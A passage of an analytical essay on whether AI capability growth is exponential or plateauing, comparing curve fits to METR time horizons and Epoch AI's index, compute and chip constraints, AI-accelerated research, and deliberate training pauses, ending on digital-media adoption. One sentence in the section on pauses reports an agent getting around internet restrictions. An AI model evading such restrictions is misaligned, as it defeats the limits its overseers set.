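| Base and reasoning components, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Probability of the task results |

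Only the single S-curve was fitted using the same measure used to score the curves, which gives it a large advantage. It also has one more adjustable parameter than METR's exponential.

Measuring errors in minutes makes the newest models dominate the result. A curve that gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2 is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. An error of 10% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 300. If errors were measured in logarithms instead, the GPT-2 error would count far more.

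The S-curve fits the early models badly by that standard. It has a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025. It can pass close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025 only if its early doubling time is roughly 75 to 85 days. Extending the curve back to March 2023 at that rate gives GPT-4 a time horizon of around ten seconds, while METR's old-set estimate was more than five minutes.

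Either scale can be reasonable. Someone who cares only about the next few models might accept a poor fit to GPT-2, and a curve fitted in logarithms can be off by hours for recent models. But only a curve that describes the whole period can support a claim that growth since 2019 was not exponential.

The error of 2,875 is also weak evidence about whether growth is exponential. If the reasoning component contributes nothing, the model with two exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, which has an error of 340. It could therefore have matched or beaten METR's error if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimize the error in minutes. They instead chose the values that made the AI models' recorded successes and failures most probable, which is reasonable but doesn't minimize that error.

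Ge and colleagues measured all these errors in-sample, on the same data they used to fit each curve. They acknowledge this and the problem of comparing curves that optimise different things. They call continued exponential growth plausible and claim only that a plateau deserves similar consideration.

### Results after the fit

New models provide the out-of-sample test that the paper lacks. METR published the earliest result, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint. On the old set of tasks, the model had a time horizon of 289 minutes, well above the S-curve's ceiling.

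For later models, METR used only the new set, which had raised the estimates by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. Dividing the later results by 1.11 and 1.55 gives a rough range for the estimates the old set would have produced. The table compares these figures with the S-curve's ceiling and with two exponentials that start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
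|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the S-curve | About 3.5 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 2.9 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days | 3.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Measured, on the old set's scale | 4.8 hours | 7.7 to 10.8 hours | At least 10.3 to 14.4 hours |

Every forecast was too low, and the S-curve was the furthest off. By spring 2026 the measured value was at least three times the S-curve's ceiling. The seven-month doubling time METR reported for the period since 2019 was also too slow, by a factor of at least two.

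The individual estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old set is from under 2 hours to 21 hours, and its range for Claude Opus 4.6 on the new set is from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee writes that the second range is so wide that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. At the low end of their ranges, both models would be compatible with the S-curve. METR also tested all the models on many of the same tasks, so an unusual selection of tasks could have raised several estimates together. But growth could have stopped at three and a half hours only if METR overestimated all three models, and Claude Mythos Preview at least threefold.

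### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a model that divides AI capability into two components:

time horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base component represents what a language model can do without extended reasoning, from its size, training data and basic training. The reasoning component represents training that teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before answering. This component is zero for models without that ability. Each component follows its own S-curve over time, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes.

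The fit puts the base component's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component's at 6 June 2026. In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until cost slowed it, and then reasoning took over, though its growth would also slow.

When several S-curves multiply, the proportional growth rate of the product is the sum of the proportional growth rates of its factors. Suppose three components each double every year at first, so their product grows eightfold a year. The product grows fourfold a year once one component has levelled off, twofold once two have, and not at all once all three have. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this stepwise slowdown for any fixed number of equally fast S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at least 2.9 early doubling times apart.

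The proof holds only if the number of components is fixed. If researchers keep adding components, there is no last inflection point, much as new kinds of lamp kept raising the efficiency of lighting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a built-in plateau unless further breakthroughs come, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely those are.

The theorem also doesn't explain why growth became faster after 2023. In a product of logistic curves, the proportional growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can still produce an acceleration because its reasoning term starts near 1 and rises when reasoning models arrive.

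The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are a weaker test of this model than of the single S-curve. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so it is hard to distinguish the two using earlier measurements. Both projections were too low by a similar factor.

The model still limits growth in the time horizon after June 2026 to less than fourfold. The reasoning component reaches its inflection point that month, at half its ceiling, so the factor that contains it can at most double. The base component is past half its ceiling by then, so it can also at most double. If the base component has almost levelled off, the time horizon can grow less than twofold.

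Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about 6.4 hours in early July 2026. From that value, the two-component model would never exceed about 26 hours on the old set's scale. If the base component is close to its ceiling, the limit would be about 13 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview may already have passed.

The inflection point for reasoning was also a forecast, more than six months after the last model in the data, and the reasoning component had only 14 months of observations. Ge and colleagues give no uncertainty range for the date, although a much later date and a higher ceiling could probably have fit the data almost as well.

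The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. This title is an assertion, whereas the February title was a question and offered "a competing hypothesis". The abstract changed much less. It keeps the argument about the inflection point and the disclaimer of any rigorous forecast, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The February version's arguments support its cautious title better than the new one, because a curve that fits as well as an exponential doesn't refute the exponential.

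### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In a comparison published in April 2026, Epoch AI scored the curves on data from after the period used to fit them. It used four capability measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks.

This out-of-sample test used an expanding window, so each new fit used one more observation than the last. Epoch AI chose the main score in advance, which was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. The eight candidates differed in which changes of pace they allowed.

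| Candidate | Changes of pace it allows |
|---|---|
| One straight line | None |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, then faster or slower growth |
| A line with at most one break | Faster or slower growth after the break |
| Log-augmented line, quadratic, power law, exponential | Gradual acceleration |
| Hyperbola | Acceleration towards infinity at a fixed date |

Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best fit on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth.

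Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with record-setting models only, with the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two daily versions of the record. They also held when it left out observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

None of the candidate curves approached a ceiling, so the test cannot show that an S-curve would have predicted worse. Only the segmented curves could have shown a slowdown, and on three measures they showed growth speeding up. If growth had been levelling off since mid-2025, the line for reasoning models should have predicted the latest results poorly.

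The winning candidate, which gives reasoning models a separate line, benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that these models had marked a turning point, but someone choosing curves in early 2024 would not have known to separate them. Training windows can keep later data out of a fit, but that data can still influence which curves are tested. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that Epoch AI says came within a few months of one another, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

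Both groups therefore attribute the recent growth largely to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a boost that will fade, whereas in Epoch AI's best curve it marks the start of a steeper line. Data from before summer 2026 could not show which is better, because the early part of an S-curve looks like a steep exponential.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index through November 2026

The ECI extends further than METR's time horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's release began in September 2026, so the record rose 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 points a year.

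Progress was uneven across fields. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top position. Claude Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166 between the two publications, so published scores can change by a couple of points without a new model.

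Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The index rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to this record, or about 19 points a year. One high value cannot establish a faster trend, but a slowdown would normally have produced values below the old trend.

The index also provides a rough check on Ge and colleagues' curves. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponded to about five ECI points. The single S-curve leaves room for about two-thirds of a doubling after GPT-5, or three or four points. The index rose 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra.

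The two-component model predicts less than two further doublings after June 2026, or less than ten points at five points per doubling. Claude Fable 5.2 is 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated that June. This counts against the two-component model too, but only weakly, because GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been the best system at the time and the five-point rule comes from less capable models.

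Evidence from inside Anthropic points to faster growth, though the public can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express reports a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 and says METR saw models the company had not released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

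The evidence from public models alone is less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes progress is accelerating, but grants that the released models could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors, so part of its faster growth was catching up. Faster progress at one company doesn't necessarily mean that the best available system is improving faster.

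### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Naam's main evidence for slower growth comes from the work that AI agents do inside companies. He estimates that agents can complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's series are 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

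OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same kind of work more favourably. From March to October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's time-horizon formula can convert these percentages into task lengths. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each task group's range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its length and fits METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

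| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% length doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's series, but the 80% length grew by less than a third in seven months. Naam and OpenAI can both be right about the direction of the data, because that depends on the reliability the user needs.

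This happens because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The agents have improved greatly on long tasks, while many failures seem to have causes other than length. The kind of work may be one such cause. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR had expected time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% series, as they had on its own tasks.

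The two 80% lengths are much less certain than the 50% ones because they are far below two hours, where the data begin. The tasks may also have changed between March and October. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rates understate the progress.

### Ceilings the data still allow

The later measurements make a ceiling of about three and a half hours very unlikely, but they provide much less evidence about higher ceilings. The table applies the logistic equation to a time horizon of 16 hours, with an early doubling time of four months.

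| Ceiling | Growth rate remaining at 16 hours | Doubling time at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 20% | 20 months |
| 32 hours | 50% | 8 months |
| 64 hours | 75% | 5.3 months |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 90% | 4.4 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year of work) | 99% | 4.0 months |

METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 3.5 to 5.3 months (107 to 161 days). Even at the limit of what METR could measure, a ceiling of 64 hours would have barely pushed the doubling time to the edge of that range. Higher ceilings would have slowed growth even less. The time-horizon data therefore cannot show whether the curve stops just short of a month of work or reaches a year.

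A ceiling of 20 hours fits the evidence less well, because it implies that progress almost stopped soon after Claude Mythos Preview. The ECI kept rising through November 2026, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Neither measure converts exactly into METR's hours. A direct test would need newer and older models to attempt the same large set of tasks, each of which takes people several days or weeks.

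## What could slow or sustain AI progress

A forecaster can't tell from the measured curve how high any ceiling would be, so they have to look at what drives the growth. Developers improve AI systems by using more computing power, or compute, to train and run them, collecting better training data, and finding better algorithms. Compute requires chips, electricity and money.

Most of the growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. The figure for power comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the figure for algorithms comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same level of ability with half the training compute.

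| Input | Growth per year | Nearest constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold | Cost |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | Total investment |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Chip production |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | Timing of new chip generations |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | Construction time, local opposition |
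| Training data | No good estimate | Supply of high-quality data |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | Compute for experiments |

### Money and chips

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Spending 3.5 times as much each year on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI observes. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

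Total investment grows much more slowly than the cost of training. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026, growing 50 to 60% a year. Training costs can grow faster than that only while they take up a rising share of total investment.

Chip supply could also slow AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies still use a minority of the world's AI compute, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world total. Within a few years they may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

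Growth in chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, its growth rate on a log scale would fall by 43%.

An older forecast put the physical limits further away. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in spring 2029. That trend implies a run of roughly 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, but outsiders can't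 check whether companies are keeping pace because they have published little about training compute since 2024.

### Electricity, inference and data

Data centres are easier to track. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but the seven-month trend would put the record at about 6 million by then. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so any larger site due by that date must already be under construction. If there is none, growth in the largest site's capacity will have slowed.

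Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the last three years came to $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in one year.

Companies also need compute for inference, or running trained systems. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If this continues, Epoch AI expects a shortage soon and higher prices for the strongest systems. More efficient software eases the problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew only 2.6-fold. A shortage would probably limit use before it limited measured ability, because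 testing a system takes far less compute than serving millions of customers.

The limit on data is the hardest to estimate, since companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of the progress credited to algorithms is progress in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain, but developers can keep creating exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps with help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that finds instead that better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of existing data. If that study is right, data is unlikely to be the first input to run short.

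### If compute growth halves

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses METR's doubling time since 2023, 131 days. This is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms, or about sevenfold a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, meaning better algorithms, and the other 54% to compute. If the compute part halves and the software part stays the same, the growth rate becomes

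1.93 × (0.46 + 0.54/2) = 1.41

and the doubling time rises to 0.693/1.41 years, or 180 days.

This assumes that software progress doesn't depend on compute, and the table shows how much that assumption matters. The last column gives the time needed to get from a 16-hour time horizon to one of 167 hours, which is a month of work.

| Growth in compute | Software progress depends on compute | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
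|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Makes no difference | 131 days | 15 months |
| Halved | No | 180 days | 20 months |
| Halved | Mostly | 238 days | 27 months |
| Halved | Entirely | 262 days | 29 months |
| Stopped | No | 285 days | 32 months |

The 46% software share comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli compares this with 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. The logarithms of these rates are 1.27 and 1.50, and 1.27 is 46% of their sum. The share is highly uncertain. Tadepalli's range of 31 to 71% gives doubling times of 153 to 200 days if compute growth halves and software progress is unaffected.

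The calculation also takes its software share from the slower trend since 2019 but its growth rate from the faster trend since 2023. If compute grew at the same pace in both periods, software would account for about 65% of the recent growth under Whitfill and colleagues' method, and halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time only to 159 days.

Halving compute growth would slow the rise of the ECI by an estimated 30%, similar to the 27% for the time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Fivefold annual growth in compute would then add 10.5 points a year, and threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency another 7. The 30% figure takes these estimates at face value, but their total of 17.5 points a year exceeds the 14 that Epoch AI measures, so at least one of the estimates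 is too high.

### Why better software may need more compute

Researchers usually test a new algorithm by training models with it, so a shortage of compute could slow software progress too. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, and that

A' ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, A' is its gain per year, and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing by A gives a growth rate, A'/A, proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if log A grows λ/β times as fast as log E. Halving the growth rate of E therefore eventually halves the growth rate of A. If growth in training compute also halves, the time horizon grows half as fast.

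When Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the model and let only compute growth slow, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute stopped growing, progress under their main model would keep slowing but not stop, because a fixed supply of experiments still produces some improvements.

They checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ mainly in size. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, flattening somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether better algorithms need more experiments. Past data can't easily settle that question either, because compute, staff and efficiency all grew together.

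Separate evidence suggests that software and compute depend on each other. Tadepalli cites a study of algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 that made training 6,930 times as efficient. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest account for a factor of 2.6. Without large training runs, most of the gain would not have appeared. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

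Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's compute plans as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Harder thresholds are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. But this forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time since 2019. If the time horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach a month in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins.

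### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can also help researchers find better algorithms, which then produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate even if compute and human staff stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

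They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is 6.5 if training compute and algorithmic efficiency affect ability in the same way. Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

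An average over the whole period can hide a recent increase. If AI gave no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those points raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains. Faster engineering also raises research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs chips as well as people. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

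Anthropic's internal figures show a larger speedup in coding than in model capability. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and reported a fourfold productivity gain, but by METR's estimate its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Some of that speedup may have come from more compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

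OpenAI's use of AI in research is growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, a rate that would multiply it 4,000-fold in a year. Growth this fast can't last long, so if it speeds up AI progress, some of that speedup could be temporary.

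In Tadepalli's model, AI progress helps research in two ways. AI can become able to do more of the tasks, or do more work per unit of compute on tasks it already does. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only the range of tasks grows, developers have to spread the same chips over more work. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research.

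Each condition requires a return above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it produces. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations with different plausible inputs, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Estimates of efficiency's growth rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 log units a year, and nearly half of the uncertainty in the outcome comes from this rate.

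The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be the main limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which means that more researchers can largely make up for fewer chips. But the elasticity was close to zero when they measured compute relative to the size of leading models, so extra researchers, human or AI, would mostly wait for chips.

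A forecaster can't identify self-sustaining acceleration from the speed of progress alone. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before growth visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast even when feedback isn't self-amplifying.

### Pauses and other deliberate limits

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that in August 2026 it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario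 Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing.

These steps had not stopped new models from appearing by November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test, published on 17 November, of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of the ECI. The test doesn't show whether OpenAI had resumed all the training it paused in September.

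A short pause delays growth without creating a ceiling. If time horizons double every 131 days, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves them 7% lower than they would have been, a difference far too small to see in METR's data. Repeatedly stopping for two weeks out of every eight would have a larger effect, lengthening the doubling time to 175 days. Halving compute growth would slow progress about as much if software were unaffected. The real effect of pauses would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep working on algorithms while training is paused.

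A pause at one company may not slow progress in the best available AI systems, since a competitor can set the next record. When a company withholds a model, progress can look slower to the public than it is, because the company may keep using and improving that model. A forecaster therefore needs to ask whether a limit applies to training or only to release, and how many companies follow it.

Governments could limit particular inputs. In Tadepalli's model, holding the return on efficiency at or below 1 prevents self-sustaining acceleration, however fast AI learns new tasks. The central estimate of this return is 1.07, so it would have to fall by about 6%. But the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52, so it might not have to fall at all, or it might have to fall by as much as 60%.

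### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters who expect a slowdown mostly point to compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One reason to expect a slowdown is that recent gains relied on rapidly increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain that rate of increase for only one or two years. The two-year limit falls in early 2027, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still rising in November 2026.

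If the ECI keeps gaining 14 points a year through 2028 even though growth in training compute clearly slows, that will count against the compute argument. If compute instead keeps growing fivefold a year and progress continues, the argument will have been wrong only about when the slowdown would come.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for short timelines, emphasises AI research by AI. According to Tadepalli, the group expects AI to do nearly all of this research within a few years, and its forecast gives a large role to systems that choose what to investigate better than the best people do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, made a more limited prediction. METR expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat, but it also expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of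 hours, which would bring one-month time horizons sooner.

The best systems approached that range in 2026, so these predictions should soon be testable. If agents do most of the research at leading companies for a year or two and compute keeps growing as before, but capability improves no faster than in 2026, that would be evidence against them. Faster progress would support them only if it exceeded what the extra compute could explain.

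Published AI forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether the growth rate of effective compute (compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without tripling the growth rate if a shortage of chips still slowed experiments.

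Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends reasoning from the human brain, rather than extrapolating, about tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Extrapolation works well for tasks AI already does with some competence, but a forecaster in 2016 who extrapolated from the abilities of that time would have missed programming and image generation. The brain shows that learning such tasks is possible with about 10^24 operations over 30 years of life. Leading AI systems already use more training compute than that, so they still need a good enough algorithm.

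To estimate when researchers will find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take a total of between 10^30 and 10^45 operations, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. The lower figure is about the most that people could have spent already, and the higher is an upper limit for evolution. A thousandfold increase in the total by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than the resulting 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on the assumed range, for which there is little evidence. Reaching 2030 without human-level AI would hardly count against the calculation, which gives that outcome a probability of 80 to 90%.

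## Whether time spent on digital media has levelled off

Time spent on digital media has a calculable upper limit, whereas nobody knows how high the ceiling on AI capability is. Total time is the number of users multiplied by the average minutes per user, so it can't exceed the number of people multiplied by the length of the day. User numbers and average minutes can move in opposite directions. If a service gains 5% more users in a year and the average time per user falls by 5%, total time hardly changes.

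### How many people are left to join

*Digital 2026 Global Overview Report* (Kemp, 2025) counts 5.66 billion social media "user identities" in October 2025, up from 2.27 billion ten years earlier. Some of these are duplicate or fake accounts, so the count doesn't exactly match the number of people. The total grew by an average of 28 million a month over the decade, but by only about 21.5 million a month in the last year. If the counts are right, absolute growth has begun to fall, so the curve has probably passed its inflection point.

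The total equals 94% of the 6.04 billion people who use the internet. At the latest pace, it would close the remaining gap of 380 million in less than 18 months, so most further growth has to come from the 2.2 billion people still offline. The number of people online depends on infrastructure and prices. In the Central African Republic, the cheapest mobile data plan costs more than a quarter of a typical monthly income. Kemp also warns that new official figures for India and China have distorted recent growth rates.

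### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the standard model of how people adopt a new product in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If Y people have adopted the product and L people will eventually adopt it, the number who adopt per year is

Y' = (p + qY/L)(L - Y)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who has yet to adopt will do so within a year, and the second is the number of such people. Innovators decide independently of others, at a rate p. Imitators respond to those who already have the product, so their rate, qY/L, rises as the product spreads. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic equation with a growth rate of q. If q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and the curve has no S shape.

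Suppose a town has 1,000 households, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, values typical of consumer durables. At first, households adopt at a rate of 30 a year, all of them innovators. Adoption is fastest after 6.2 years, when 461 households have the product and 111 a year are adopting it, 94 of them as imitators. Innovators therefore matter most at the start, when there is hardly anyone to imitate.

Facebook is a good test because it published its number of monthly users for almost two decades.

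| End of year | Monthly users (millions) | Added during the year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 145 | 87 |
| 2010 | 608 | 248 |
| 2013 | 1,228 | 172 |
| 2017 | 2,129 | 269 |
| 2020 | 2,797 | 299 |
| 2022 | 2,963 | 51 |
| 2023 | 3,065 | 102 |

By the end of 2013, the number of users Facebook added each year had fallen for three years in a row, as it would after an inflection point. If we fit the Bass equation to the year-end figures from 2004 to 2013 by least squares, roughly as Bass did for the products he studied, we get a ceiling of 1.27 billion users. Facebook passed that ceiling within three months. The same method with data up to 2023 gives a ceiling of about 3.3 billion.

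Bass's equation assumes that L is fixed, but cheap smartphones and mobile data kept adding people who could join. According to Kemp, the number of internet users has doubled since November 2014. Independent evidence makes the later ceiling more believable. About 4.7 billion people were online in 2025 outside China, which blocks Facebook, and Facebook's last published user count is roughly two-thirds of that number. The equation also leaves out people who quit, so it can't predict a decline.

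Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped publishing this series after 2023. It now reports the number of people who use at least one of its apps each day, which was 3.58 billion in December 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. That figure includes WhatsApp and Instagram, so it can rise while Facebook use stays flat.

### A budget of 24 hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) shows how much time digital media can compete for. Interviewers asked roughly 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before. The averages for 2025 cover weekdays and weekends, and people with and without jobs.

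| Activity | Hours per day |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 9.03 |
| Washing, dressing and other personal care | 0.77 |
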